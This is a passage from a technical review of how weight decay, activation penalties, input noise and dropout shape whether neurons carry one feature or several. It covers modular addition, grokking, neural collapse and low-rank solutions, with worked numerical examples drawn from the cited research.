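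A network can predict every cluster correctly and still mix features. Li and colleagues constructed one in which each neuron's weights are the sum of all the centres in its class, plus an extra copy of its own cluster's centre. The extra copy is enough to make the correct output the largest. This network is no more robust than the averaged one, and with five clusters per class, its squared weight norm is eight times that of the decoupled network for the same margin. The finer labels therefore give separate neurons a smaller norm than this mixed solution, but they don't guarantee that gradient descent will reach it.

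Li and colleagues also tested the theory on CIFAR-10 by grouping its ten classes into two sets of five. They replaced the last layer of a trained image classifier with a small two-layer ReLU network and treated the average activation for each class as a feature. When the small network was trained on the two group labels, its weights overlapped about equally with all five features in their group, but when it was trained on all ten class labels, they mostly matched one feature each. Image classifiers trained from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were also more robust with ten labels than with two. This fits the theory, but the experiment measured only robustness, which finer labels could improve in other ways.

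### Modular addition

Margin maximisation separates features in modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number P. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 gives 2. The network receives two numbers, a and b, as one-hot vectors and has to choose the correct answer c from P options.

Networks often solve this task with waves. If P is an odd prime, any list of P weights can be written as a constant plus (P − 1)/2 waves of different frequencies. The function cos(2πr(a + b − c)/P), where r is the frequency, is largest when c is the correct answer, so a network can add up several such waves and choose the c with the highest total. The natural features here are the frequencies, so a neuron whose weights contain a single frequency is monosemantic. It would look highly polysemantic if we treated each number as a feature, because it responds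 to many numbers.

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) studied networks with one hidden layer of at least 4(P − 1) neurons, each of which squares its input. They proved that if such a network has the largest possible margin on the full set of additions, each active neuron uses a single frequency in all its weights, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. Networks whose neurons mix frequencies can also answer every addition correctly, but their margins are smaller.

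The reason is that frequencies in the same neuron contribute to the margin separately. A neuron has three lists of weights, for a, for b and for the answer. Its average contribution to the margin is proportional to a sum over frequencies, where each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in the three lists. Splitting the squared weights equally between two frequencies divides each strength by √2 and each product by 2.83, so the two products together give 71% of the margin that one frequency would give. An equal split among q frequencies divides the margin by √q. The frequencies also can't share output weights here, because each needs its own wave in the output.

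The theorem uses an unusual norm, which adds up the cubes of the neurons' norms instead of their squares. Splitting a squaring neuron into copies doesn't change this norm, just as splitting a ReLU neuron doesn't change the ordinary penalty on squared weights. Networks trained with the cubed penalty had almost perfectly single-frequency neurons. In ReLU networks trained with the ordinary penalty, the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of a neuron's power (the sum of its squared wave strengths), so the frequencies were nearly but not completely separated.

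### Delayed generalisation

Modular addition is also the standard example of grokking, where a network fits its training data early but does well on new examples only much later. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) traced what changes inside a small transformer during this delay.

They distinguished three phases. The network memorised the training examples in the first 1,400 epochs, or passes through the data. From then until about epoch 9,400, the training and test losses hardly changed, but the network gradually built a circuit that adds numbers using waves. The researchers detected this by removing either the frequencies that the final circuit uses or all the others. Training performance depended increasingly on the circuit's frequencies, and the sum of squared weights fell. The test loss dropped suddenly only in the last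 phase, up to about epoch 14,000, when the weights shrank sharply and became more concentrated on a few frequencies.

A network's features can therefore change substantially while its training accuracy stays perfect. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, because the circuit needs a smaller weight norm than memorisation does. The weights were shrinking while the training loss was flat, which supports this explanation.

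He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tracked the frequencies inside individual neurons. They trained a ReLU network on three quarters of all additions with strong weight decay. While the network was memorising, all the frequencies in each neuron grew, at different speeds. Later, the strongest frequency kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and the test loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominated and slowly improved the remaining predictions. The network's mixed neurons became less mixed after training accuracy had reached 100%.

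### How frequencies compete within a neuron

The frequency a neuron ends up with depends on the random starting weights. He et al. analysed networks with small initial weights and squaring neurons, and found that frequencies at first grow independently of one another. A frequency grows fastest if it starts strong and its phases (the positions of its peaks) in the incoming and output weights already match. When they trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons on all the additions for P = 23, every neuron ended up with one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies.

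Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derived similar equations from the statistics of the training data, without assuming in advance that waves would matter. They also included weight decay. If the phases match and a frequency has the same strength z in all three lists of weights, the equations reduce to

dz/dt = C z^2 − λ z

where C is a positive constant and λ is the strength of the weight decay. The growth term contains z^2, so small initial advantages become very large. With C = 1 and no weight decay, suppose two frequencies start at 0.010 and 0.008. When the first reaches 1, the second has reached only 0.04, and a lead of 25% has become a factor of 26.

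With weight decay, a frequency grows only if its strength is above the threshold λ/C, and otherwise shrinks to zero. If λ is 0.009 in the same example, only the first frequency survives. If λ is 0.012, both disappear and the neuron shuts down.

Starting weights and a threshold also determine the winner in the one-hot autoencoder, but there several features can end up on the same neuron. Here, each neuron keeps one frequency. Several neurons can keep the same one, but that doesn't make any of them polysemantic.

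Wang and colleagues tested the effect of weight decay on networks with much more width than P. They trained on 80% of the additions and replaced 10% of the training labels with random ones:

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fits correct and random labels, fails on new additions |
| 0.0001 | Fits both and solves almost all new additions |
| 0.0005 | Solves new additions and ignores the random labels |
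| 0.001 | Training fails |

With weight decay, most neurons shrank towards zero. The few that grew each had a dominant frequency, and they grew mainly because of the correctly labelled examples. The equations strictly apply only while the weights are small, so they explain how one frequency starts to outgrow the others better than they explain the final network.

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, studied the later stage, after the network has fitted its training data. With squared error, weight decay prevents a perfect fit and leaves a small error even when every classification is correct. For a network with two layers of weights and no biases, the fraction of a target pattern that remains unfitted is approximately

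2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

where Λ measures how easily the current features can produce that pattern. If λ is 0.01, this fraction is 2% for Λ = 1 but 67% for Λ = 0.01. The error is therefore relatively largest for patterns that the network represents poorly, and under the conditions of the theory it strengthens the features that these patterns need.

The theory predicts that the delay before generalisation is inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. Pracher and colleagues confirmed this in thousands of ReLU networks and in a small transformer. Too much weight decay prevents the useful features from becoming strong enough, and still more prevents the network from fitting the training data at all. However, the timing doesn't prove that features are changing, since linear models with fixed features can show the same kind of delay, as Pracher and colleagues point out.

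In the merger example, the error left by weight decay also drives the change, but there it mixes features within neurons. With a single output and equal targets, the error increases a neuron's weights on features that another neuron already handles. In modular addition, by contrast, the neurons end up with separate frequencies. Long training with weight decay can therefore make neurons more or less polysemantic, depending on which arrangement needs less weight for the task.

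## How weight decay changes the number of dimensions in use

Besides merging features within single neurons, weight decay affects how many features a layer represents and how many dimensions they use. These two numbers can change separately, so the experimental results seem to conflict. Stronger decay reduces superposition in one model, but in others it makes classes share dimensions even though there are enough for each class to have its own.

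### Fewer features in the toy model

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used weight decay to control the amount of superposition in the toy model. Their networks had 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions, and each input contained one active feature on average. Some features were more frequent than others. In one set of runs, the tenth most common feature appeared a tenth as often as the most common one.

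The experiments on these networks used ten weight-decay settings between −1 and 1. The positive settings are ordinary weight decay. The negative settings push each feature vector's length towards 1, which keeps even very rare features represented. Simply reversing ordinary weight decay would instead make the weights grow without limit.

After training, most feature vectors had a length close to either 0 or 1, so Liu and colleagues counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 1/2. With strongly negative weight decay, the networks represented nearly all 1,000 features, or up to 100 per dimension. With strong positive decay, the number of represented features fell to about the number of dimensions or below. Superposition decreased because the networks dropped the rare features rather than giving them separate dimensions. The remaining frequent features were few enough to fit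 without much overlap.

A simplified calculation shows why rare features disappear first. Suppose a feature is active with probability p and doesn't overlap with any other. As in these experiments, its value when active is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, so the average squared value is 4/3. If its vector has length r, the output is r^2 times the correct value, and the expected error is (4/3) p (1 − r^2)^2. Adding a penalty of λr^2 and minimising the total gives

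r^2 = 1 − 3λ/(8p)

or zero if this is negative. The network therefore drops any feature with a frequency below 3λ/8. For λ = 0.01, this threshold is 0.00375, and only 35 of the 1,000 features are frequent enough if their frequencies fall as in the example above. A layer with 100 dimensions would then leave 65 unused.

The threshold doesn't depend on the width (m), so weight decay can remove features that would have fitted. Liu and colleagues observed this too. Their networks came closest to representing exactly the m most frequent features at a setting of about 0.5, and stronger decay suppressed some features that had room. (The calculation assumes plain gradient descent. Liu and colleagues used the optimiser AdamW, which rescales the gradients but not the decay, so their settings don't translate directly into values of λ.)

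The networks with more superposition had lower losses at the same width. Their loss fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the width, for many frequency distributions. In networks with little superposition, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. In four families of open language models, the width-dependent part of the loss fell approximately as 1/m^0.91, close to the 1/m found with strong superposition.

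The ten settings were evenly spaced and skipped zero, so these runs compare weight decay with a rule that fixes the vectors' lengths, rather than with ordinary training without decay. The features also outnumbered the dimensions by at least ten to one, so the experiment can't show whether weight decay would separate overlapping features in a layer with room for all of them. Language models show strong superposition without the negative setting. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' cross-entropy loss may be one reason, but they didn't test this.

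### Why depth favours fewer dimensions

The toy model uses the same weight matrix to compress the features and to recover them. Deep networks multiply many different matrices, which changes which solutions have the smallest weight norm.

A matrix maps certain perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions, scaling each by its own factor, called a singular value. The number of nonzero singular values is the matrix's rank, which is the number of dimensions it uses. The rank can be much smaller than the number of neurons.

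Suppose a network has L linear layers whose combined effect is a matrix with singular values s_1, s_2 and so on. The smallest total squared weight that can produce this matrix is

L (s_1^(2/L) + s_2^(2/L) + …)

*The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) uses a known result to explain why weight decay favours low rank. For an L-layer network to stretch a direction by a factor of s, the layers' factors must multiply to s. Weight decay penalises the sum of their squares, which is smallest when the factors are equal, so each layer stretches the direction by s^(1/L) and adds s^(2/L) to the sum.

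For example, compare a matrix that has two singular values of 1 with a matrix that has a single one of √2. Their squares add up to 2 in both cases, so with one layer the costs are equal. With more layers, using a single dimension costs less:

| Layers (L) | Two singular values of 1 | One singular value of √2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 8 | 4.76 | 0.59 |
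| 10 | 20 | 10.72 | 0.54 |

As L grows, s^(2/L) approaches 1 for any nonzero s, so the total squared weight approaches L times the rank. Weight decay then acts almost like a fixed penalty on each dimension in use.

The network still has to fit its training data, which limits how far weight decay can reduce the rank. A linear network needs rank 10 to produce ten independent outputs exactly. But a classifier only needs to give the correct class the highest score. It could represent ten classes as unit vectors in a plane, 36 degrees apart, and use inner products as scores. The correct class then scores 1, and the next highest score is 0.81. Scaling up all the scores makes the cross-entropy loss as small as desired. Garrod and Keating note that two dimensions are enough to do this for any number of classes.

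### Neural collapse

Many classifiers use far more than two dimensions. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern called neural collapse, which develops in the last hidden layer when training continues after the network has classified every training example correctly. The activations of all training examples from the same class converge to a single vector. Measured from their common average, these class vectors have equal lengths, and the angles between them are equal and as large as possible. The output weights for each class point in the same direction as its class vector, and the network assigns each example to the class with the nearest vector. Deep neural collapse is the same pattern in earlier layers.

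A collapsed layer uses K − 1 dimensions for K classes, or K dimensions if the class vectors are at right angles, as in models without biases. If we treat the classes as the features, they have almost no unnecessary overlap. Individual neurons can still be polysemantic, because rotating all the class vectors together preserves the pattern. The layer also loses every other feature of the training examples, since all examples of a class have the same activations.

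Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, showed how such a collapse limits the number of dimensions in later layers. When training with weight decay converges, the decay term exactly balances the gradient of the loss, so each weight matrix is proportional to its gradient. Each training example contributes a matrix of rank at most 1 to that gradient. If all the examples have collapsed to K points at some layer, the gradients of all later weight matrices have rank at most K, and so do the matrices themselves. If there are ten classes and each has collapsed to one point, these matrices have rank at most 10, even in layers with 1,000 neurons.

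If the examples have only partly collapsed, the distance between a weight matrix and the nearest matrix of rank K or less is at most proportional to the remaining variation within the clusters, divided by the strength of the weight decay. Weaker decay therefore loosens the bound. The bound also allows the network to use fewer dimensions than classes.

### Sharing dimensions can beat collapse

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*, proved that using fewer dimensions is often better under weight decay. In their simplified network, the outputs of the early layers are free variables, as if those layers could produce any activations. L weight matrices follow, with ReLUs between them. The loss is squared error plus a penalty on the squares of all the weights and free variables.

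In this model, deep neural collapse is not optimal if there are at least four weight matrices and at least six classes, or three weight matrices and at least ten classes. This holds even if every layer has at least as many neurons as classes. Earlier work had proved that collapse is optimal with only two classes or two weight matrices.

Súkeník and colleagues proved this by constructing a better solution. With ten classes, one can name each class after a different pair of numbers from 1 to 5. The intermediate layers then need only five dimensions, one for each number, so class {1, 2} activates dimensions 1 and 2. Two classes overlap if they share a number. The construction aligns these dimensions with neurons, so every active neuron in these layers responds to four classes.

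The last hidden layer, which has one neuron for each pair, makes the classes separable again. The neuron for {1, 2} has a weight of −1 on dimensions 1 and 2 and +1 on the other three. Apart from a common scale, it receives −2 from class {1, 2}, 0 from classes that share one number with it, and 2 from classes that share none. The ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so the neuron responds only to {3, 4}, {3, 5} and {4, 5}. The activations have rank 5 before the ReLU and rank 10 after it, so the final weight matrix can turn them into ten independent outputs.

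With r dimensions, this method can represent r(r − 1)/2 classes, so 20 dimensions are enough for 190 classes. With four or more weight matrices, its advantage over collapse grows with the number of classes. In the best solution, examples from the same class still converge to one vector in the last hidden layer. Low-rank bias therefore conflicts with the separation between classes but not with the collapse within them.

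Garrod and Keating extended the result to cross-entropy loss, starting with networks whose layers after the free features are linear. Their alternative arranges the classes in pairs that point in opposite directions, so ten classes need only five dimensions. Suppose there is one training example per class and the correct score must exceed every other score by at least 1. The scores in the collapsed solution have nine singular values of 1, while those in the paired solution have five singular values of 2. The free features count as an extra layer in the formula, which gives these total squared weights:

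| Weight matrices (L) | Collapsed classes | Paired classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 20 |
| 2 | 27 | 23.8 |
| 3 | 36 | 28.3 |

Collapse is better with one weight matrix, but pairing is better with two or more. The paired solution also fits the data slightly better, because each correct score exceeds the score of the opposite class by 2. Garrod and Keating proved that collapse can't be optimal in these linear models with two weight matrices and at least six classes, or with three or more matrices and at least four classes. Under an additional assumption, they proved a version for ReLU layers that covers networks with at least five weight matrices and ten classes.

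In these solutions, classes have overlapping directions even though there are enough dimensions to keep them apart. Because of weight decay, this feature mixing lowers the training loss. It is not superposition, because the classes don't outnumber the dimensions.

### Why training often reaches collapse anyway

Gradient descent can find these low-rank solutions. Súkeník and colleagues trained their simplified model ten times with ten classes, four weight matrices and 30 neurons per layer. The intermediate layers ended up with ranks between 5 and 8, and in a few runs the overlaps matched those of the construction based on pairs of numbers.

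They also attached five fully connected layers to an image classifier and trained the whole network with ordinary weight decay. In the third of these layers, the ten class vectors took up eight or nine dimensions for CIFAR-10 and between five and seven for MNIST. These runs used strong decay, which CIFAR-10 needed for the number of dimensions to fall below ten.

In the simplified model, stronger decay led to lower ranks, while very weak decay sometimes led to collapse. Wider layers also made collapse more likely, although the low-rank solutions had lower losses. Widening a layer can therefore reduce overlap even when the layer already has enough dimensions for every feature, so a reduction alone doesn't show that it had too few before.

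Garrod and Keating give several reasons why training often finds collapsed solutions, even though they have a higher loss than low-rank ones. When weight decay is weak, some collapsed solutions have zero gradient and no direction in which the loss curves downwards, so gradient descent can get stuck there. The difference in loss between the two kinds of solution also shrinks towards zero as weight decay gets weaker.

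Garrod and Keating explain the effect of width by arguing that a wide network has more ways to build a collapsed solution. Rotating the directions inside the hidden layers changes the weights but not the outputs, so each solution belongs to a family of equivalent ones. Solutions of higher rank have more directions to rotate, and their families have more dimensions. As the network gets wider, the ratio of the family's dimension for collapse to that for a solution of rank r approaches (K − 1)/r, which is 1.8 for ten classes and rank 5.

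Garrod and Keating acknowledge that this argument is heuristic. A larger set of solutions doesn't necessarily attract more starting points, and low-rank solutions still appeared in their experiments when the ratio was above 1. Differences in how flat the loss is around the solutions don't seem to explain the preference either. Garrod and Keating think a full explanation must include the initialisation scale and the implicit bias of gradient descent, which they didn't study.

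### Collapse in wide networks

The simplified models leave out the early layers, so they can't show that training a complete network produces collapse. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) proved that gradient descent with weight decay makes examples of the same class converge in certain complete networks.

The proof uses squared error and requires a first layer with at least as many neurons as there are training examples. From the second layer on, layer widths must not increase. The activation functions must be smooth with a slope that is always positive, which excludes the ReLU, and the network must end with at least two linear layers. The initial weights must also meet a condition, which is possible if the second layer's weights start small and the other layers' weights start large.

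The convergence within classes follows from a low training error and from balance between the final linear layers. Layers are balanced when neighbouring ones stretch corresponding directions by nearly the same amounts, and weight decay produces this balance. To prove that the class vectors are also nearly at right angles, Jacot and colleagues need the solution either to be close to the global optimum or to fit the data almost perfectly and remain stable at large learning rates.

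Additional linear layers help make the class vectors perpendicular. If the linear layers together stretch one direction 16 times as much as another, each layer has a ratio of 4 when there are two balanced layers, and a ratio of 2 when there are four. Each layer therefore stretches the directions more equally as the number of linear layers grows.

This result and the theorem of Súkeník and colleagues both involve weight decay and squared error, but they are compatible because the final layers here are linear. Linear layers can't increase the rank, so if the network has to produce ten independent outputs, each of those layers must have rank at least 10. The classes can share five dimensions only if a later ReLU separates them again, as in the construction based on pairs of numbers.

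### Effective width collapse

Weight decay can also reduce the number of distinct neurons in a layer. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, studied networks with one hidden ReLU layer that learn to predict a number. They proved that even with infinitely many neurons, the incoming weights and biases end up along at most

2P − 1

different directions. Here P is the number of ways in which a straight line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent can split the training inputs into two groups, including the case where one group is empty. Neurons that have the same direction act as one neuron, so Liang and colleagues call this effective width collapse.

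The bound depends on the training inputs but not on the number of neurons. For three points on a line, P is 3, so there are at most five directions. For 100 training examples with ten input variables, the bound can reach about 35 trillion. In a simulation with two input variables and 1,000 neurons, the weights gathered along a few directions.

The theorem holds for any positive amount of weight decay and doesn't require the inputs to be at right angles, unlike the result of Boursier and colleagues. It assumes an infinitely wide network that trains with very small, slightly noisy steps until its distribution of weights stops changing, after which the noise shrinks to zero. Liang and colleagues assume that the distribution converges as the noise shrinks, because nobody has proved that it always does.

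They also proved that no two of the final directions produce the same pattern of active, inactive and borderline training inputs. This fits with the fact that merging two neurons that are active on the same inputs reduces their total weight.

Effective width collapse doesn't determine whether the remaining neurons are polysemantic. With n one-hot inputs, any group of inputs can be split from the rest, so P is 2^(n−1) and the bound is 2^n − 1. This is also the number of groups of features a neuron could respond to. The bound therefore allows a separate neuron for each feature as well as a single neuron for all of them. Effective width also differs from rank, because many directions can lie in the same plane.

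### Dropping features or sharing dimensions

Weight decay can reduce or increase crowding. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with 100 dimensions, strong decay could reduce the number of represented features from 1,000 to about 100, so each dimension went from ten features to about one. In Súkeník and colleagues' ten-class construction, the number of classes stays the same but the number of dimensions falls from ten to five, so each dimension goes from one class to two.

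One reason for the difference is how much the network loses by dropping a feature. Rare features contribute little to the loss of the toy model, so ignoring them can save more in weight than it costs in accuracy. A classifier with ten equally common classes would get a tenth of its examples wrong if it ignored one class. It can save weight by making the classes share dimensions instead, as long as it can still tell them apart. (If the decay is strong enough, the classifier gives up fitting the data too, and its outputs shrink to zero.)

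Depth also matters. The one-hot autoencoder with two features and two neurons fits its data perfectly whether the features have perpendicular or opposite directions. The matrix that maps the inputs to the sums before the output ReLU has two singular values of 1 if the directions are perpendicular, and one of 2 if they are opposite. With two linear layers, both arrangements have a total squared weight of 4, so weight decay doesn't favour either. With four linear layers before the ReLU, the total is 8 for perpendicular directions but only 5.66 for opposite ones. Weight decay therefore favours putting both features in one dimension in the deeper network, even though a second dimension is available.

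## Penalties on activations, noise and dropout

Weight decay penalizes a weight by the same amount whether its feature is active on every input or on one in a million. A penalty on activations is averaged over the training inputs, so its size depends on how often the features are active and on which of their values occur together.

The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of a layer's activations, and the L2 penalty adds up their squares. Rotating the hidden vectors of a linear layer doesn't change their lengths, so an L2 penalty can't favour the neurons over any other set of axes. But the L1 penalty on a hidden vector of length 1 is 1 if the vector lies on a single neuron and 10 if it spreads evenly over 100 neurons. It therefore favours having few active neurons on each input, which isn't the same as having few features per neuron.

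The L2 penalty also depends on the axes if activations can't be negative. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) lists non-negativity among the biological details that break the rotational symmetry of a neural code. If a feature takes both positive and negative values, a non-negative neuron can represent it only with a positive offset, which adds to its activation on every input. A mixed neuron may need a larger or smaller offset than separate neurons.

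### Two features on two neurons

Suppose two features, x_1 and x_2, each range from −1 to 1. In one dataset, the four combinations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) are equally common. In another, only one feature is active at a time, so the inputs are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The features are uncorrelated in both datasets.

The network can give each feature its own neuron, or it can rotate the features by 45 degrees, so that one neuron carries 0.71 (x_1 + x_2) and the other 0.71 (x_1 − x_2). The weights have the same total size either way. If activations can't be negative, each neuron gets the smallest offset that keeps it at zero or above. The average penalties are:

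| Penalty | Activations | All four corners: separate | All four corners: rotated | One at a time: separate | One at a time: rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | any sign | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | never negative | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| L1 | any sign | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |
| L1 | never negative | 2 | 2.83 | 2 | 1.41 |

When activations must be non-negative, the offset a mixed neuron needs depends on which combinations of features occur. When all four corners occur, x_1 + x_2 can fall to −2, so the mixed neuron needs an offset of 1.41, compared with 1 for a separate neuron. When only one feature is active at a time, the sum never falls below −1 and an offset of 0.71 is enough.

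If activations can have either sign, the L1 penalty is instead lower for the rotated arrangement. With all four corners, this arrangement needs only one active neuron per input, because either the sum or the difference of the features is zero. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) give a similar explanation for why an L1 penalty on activations didn't separate continuous features in their simulations at any strength they tried. The penalty did separate six one-hot categories, but the autoencoder of Lecomte and colleagues still had some shared neurons under the same kind of penalty.

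### When separate neurons need the least energy

Whittington and colleagues call the L2 penalty on activations an energy cost, by analogy with the brain. They proved that non-negativity and a low energy cost favour monosemantic neurons if the features are independent. Suppose each feature has mean 0, variance σ^2 and a range from −a to a. Let M_jk be the weight of feature k on neuron j, and C the total variance of the activations. With the smallest possible offsets, the energy is

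(1 + a^2/σ^2) C + a^2 Σ_j Σ_(k≠l) |M_jk| |M_jl|

The first part is the same for every arrangement with the same total variance. The second is zero only if no neuron carries more than one feature. In the example with four corners, the first part is 4 in both cases, while the second is 0 for the separate neurons and 2 for the rotated ones.

The total variance has to stay fixed, or the network could lower its energy by shrinking every activation towards zero. In a trained network, a penalty on the weights prevents this, because smaller activations need larger output weights.

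Real features are rarely independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, found the exact condition for any finite dataset. They assume that the hidden layer is linear and non-negative, that it has more neurons than features, and that a linear readout recovers every feature perfectly. For two features with mean 0, each oriented so that its largest value is at least as far from zero as its smallest, separate neurons are optimal if

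(min(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2))^2 + 2 w_1 w_2 avg(x_1 x_2) > (w_1 min x_1)^2 + (w_2 min x_2)^2

for every pair of nonzero weights w_1 and w_2. The minima and the average run over the dataset. The left side contains the squared offset of a mixed neuron and the effect of correlation on its variance, and the right side contains the squared offsets of two separate neurons. If the inequality fails for even one pair of weights, the best network mixes the features to some extent. The strength of the weight penalty doesn't appear in the condition. (With more features, there is one squared offset for each feature and one correlation term for each pair.)

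For w_1 = w_2 = 1, the left side is 4 if all four corners occur and 1 if only one feature is active at a time. The right side is 2 in both cases. Removing all four corners equally from the dataset keeps the features uncorrelated, and separate neurons remain optimal as long as x_1 + x_2 falls below −1.41 on some input; otherwise, mixing is better.

Correlation alone needn't cause mixing. Suppose (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each make up 45% of the inputs and the other two corners make up 5% each, which gives a correlation of 0.8. The left side is then 5.6 for weights of 1 and 1, and 2.4 for weights of 1 and −1, both still above 2. Separate neurons are optimal because every corner occurs, however rarely. This is why Dorrell and colleagues emphasise the joint range of the features rather than their independence.

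Two waves are a natural example of a missing corner. If one wave has twice the frequency of the other, cos(2t) is always 1 when cos(t) is −1, so the two never reach their minima together. Dorrell and colleagues proved that a linear recurrent network under these constraints should mix two such waves. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves come arbitrarily close to every corner and the network should keep them separate. The same pattern appeared in experiments with ReLU recurrent networks.

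### Cutting corners in trained networks

Dorrell and colleagues also trained a feedforward ReLU network on images with a single bright pixel. The network had to output which of nine regions contained the pixel and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. When region and position were independent, the hidden neurons separated them if the network was trained with penalties on activations and weights, but not without these constraints.

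Removing corner combinations from the training data made the neurons increasingly mixed, but removing the combinations along the diagonal did not, even though it changed the data more drastically. Correlating the features while keeping the corners caused less mixing than removing corners, even when both made the features equally dependent. The same patterns appeared in a nonlinear autoencoder and in an image model that limits each activation to a few possible values. These results support the range condition outside the linear setting of the proof, though only as a trend.

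Rare corners matter so much in the theory because it requires perfect reconstruction. In one example, Dorrell and colleagues gave a corner a probability of 1%. The neurons stayed monosemantic when errors were penalised heavily. When the penalty was lighter, the network made an error on the rare corner and mixed the features, which used less energy.

The condition favours separate neurons for two independent features that are usually zero and otherwise positive, because both are at their minimum on most inputs. The preference is weak, though. If each feature is active 1% of the time, with a value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, putting both on one neuron raises the energy from about 0.00667 to 0.00672. Most of the pressure to separate them must then come from the output weights needed to tell them apart.

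Another simulation shows how researchers can mistake a monosemantic neuron for a mixed one. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but range-independent, and each neuron encoded one object. When they analysed the neurons using only two of the objects, the neurons that encoded the third appeared to respond to both of those two.

### How spare ReLU neurons remove the preference

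The results for linear codes don't cover every ReLU network. Whittington and colleagues corrected their published theorem about features that a network must recover from mixed inputs, because it fails if the activations are a nonlinear function of the features. Their counterexample uses four ReLU neurons for two features. For any signed quantity u, such as 0.71 (x_1 + x_2), one neuron computes ReLU(u) and another computes ReLU(−u). The first output minus the second is u, the squared outputs sum to u^2, and neither neuron needs an offset.

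If the features are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, a mixed code of this kind has an energy of 2/3. The best linear code with the same total squared output weight has an energy of 4/3. Whittington and colleagues proved that no non-negative code with these output weights can have an energy below 2/3.

However, two neurons can carry the positive and negative parts of x_1 and two others those of x_2, and these monosemantic pairs have the same energy and weight norm as the mixture. Pairs of ReLU neurons restore the rotational symmetry that non-negativity broke, so an L2 penalty may not favour separate features in a layer with two neurons per feature. With an L1 penalty, the penalty on a pair carrying a signed value u is |u|, the same as for one neuron whose activation can have either sign. If all four corners occur, the L1 penalty favours the mixture.

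Whittington and colleagues nevertheless found monosemantic neurons in ReLU networks with five hidden layers of 180 to 188 neurons, trained on six independent features with penalties on activations and weights. Every layer separated the features when the inputs were linear mixtures of them, but only the later layers did when the researchers cubed the inputs. The corrected theorem doesn't explain why these networks avoided mixed pairs. Training may produce monosemantic neurons for a reason the energy calculation leaves out.

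### Noise on the inputs

Random noise can act like an activation penalty even if the loss doesn't contain one. Bricken and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones. Let r_i be the error in output i without noise, and ξ_i the change that the noise causes in that output. The average loss for one image is

Σ_i ( r_i^2 − 2 r_i avg(ξ_i) + avg(ξ_i^2) )

The first term is the ordinary loss. Bricken and colleagues worked out the other two terms for ReLU neurons and found that noise encourages sparse activity, a wide activation margin and specialised weights.

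Sparse activity helps by reducing the noise that neurons pass on. If the input noise has standard deviation σ and a neuron's incoming weights have norm |w|, the noise reaching the neuron has standard deviation σ|w|. The neuron transmits all of this noise when it is far above the ReLU's threshold and almost none when it is far below.

The activation margin is the distance from the threshold. A neuron at the threshold cuts off the negative half of the noise, which raises its average activation by 0.40 σ|w|. Two standard deviations from the threshold, on either side, the shift is about 0.008 σ|w|. Neurons therefore do best if they are clearly off on most inputs and clearly on for the rest. Larger incoming weights don't help, because they amplify the noise as much as the signal.

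Noise favours specialised weights because of how it affects pairs of neurons. Two active neurons with similar incoming weights receive similar noise, and if their output weights are also similar, their errors add up. Neurons that respond to different features, or are rarely active together, avoid this.

Bricken and colleagues trained a layer of 10,000 neurons on image descriptions of 256 numbers each. More noise led to fewer active neurons per image, and no neuron was permanently inactive. When they trained on raw pixels instead, many neurons became detectors for edges or spots. They also added noise in front of the neuron layers of a small GPT-2 language model. At one noise level, the share of active neurons fell from 17% to 6% in the first layer, from 18% to 2% in the second and from 30% to 13% in the third. The networks largely stayed sparse after the noise stopped.

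The effect was weaker in image classifiers, possibly because interference does less harm when a network only has to distinguish ten classes. Noise didn't produce sparsity in sigmoid and tanh neurons, whose outputs level off at both ends. Noise added only in deeper layers of a three-layer network also didn't have the intended effect, because the preceding layers learned larger weights that made the noise small relative to the signal.

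Bricken and colleagues suggest that noise might reduce polysemanticity, but they didn't count how many features each neuron responds to. Sparse activity isn't enough to show a reduction, because a neuron that is active on 2% of inputs could respond to one feature or to two unrelated features that each occur on 1%.

### Dropout

Dropout regularises a network by setting each neuron's activation to zero with probability D at every training step. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, compare it to a communication channel that loses part of each message. If a layer can carry information C and the network has no protection against losses, about C(1 − D)^N remains after N layers with dropout. With error correction, the network can preserve about C(1 − D). For D = 0.2 and ten layers, these amounts are about 11% and 80% of C.

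Error correction requires redundancy, so the network must spread information over several neurons. Marshall and Kirchner conclude that dropout discourages monosemantic neurons. They trained an image autoencoder with different dropout rates and found that higher rates generally concentrated the hidden activity in fewer directions. Random projections of the activity also contained more information about the input. Both findings indicate redundancy, but neither measures how many features a neuron carries.

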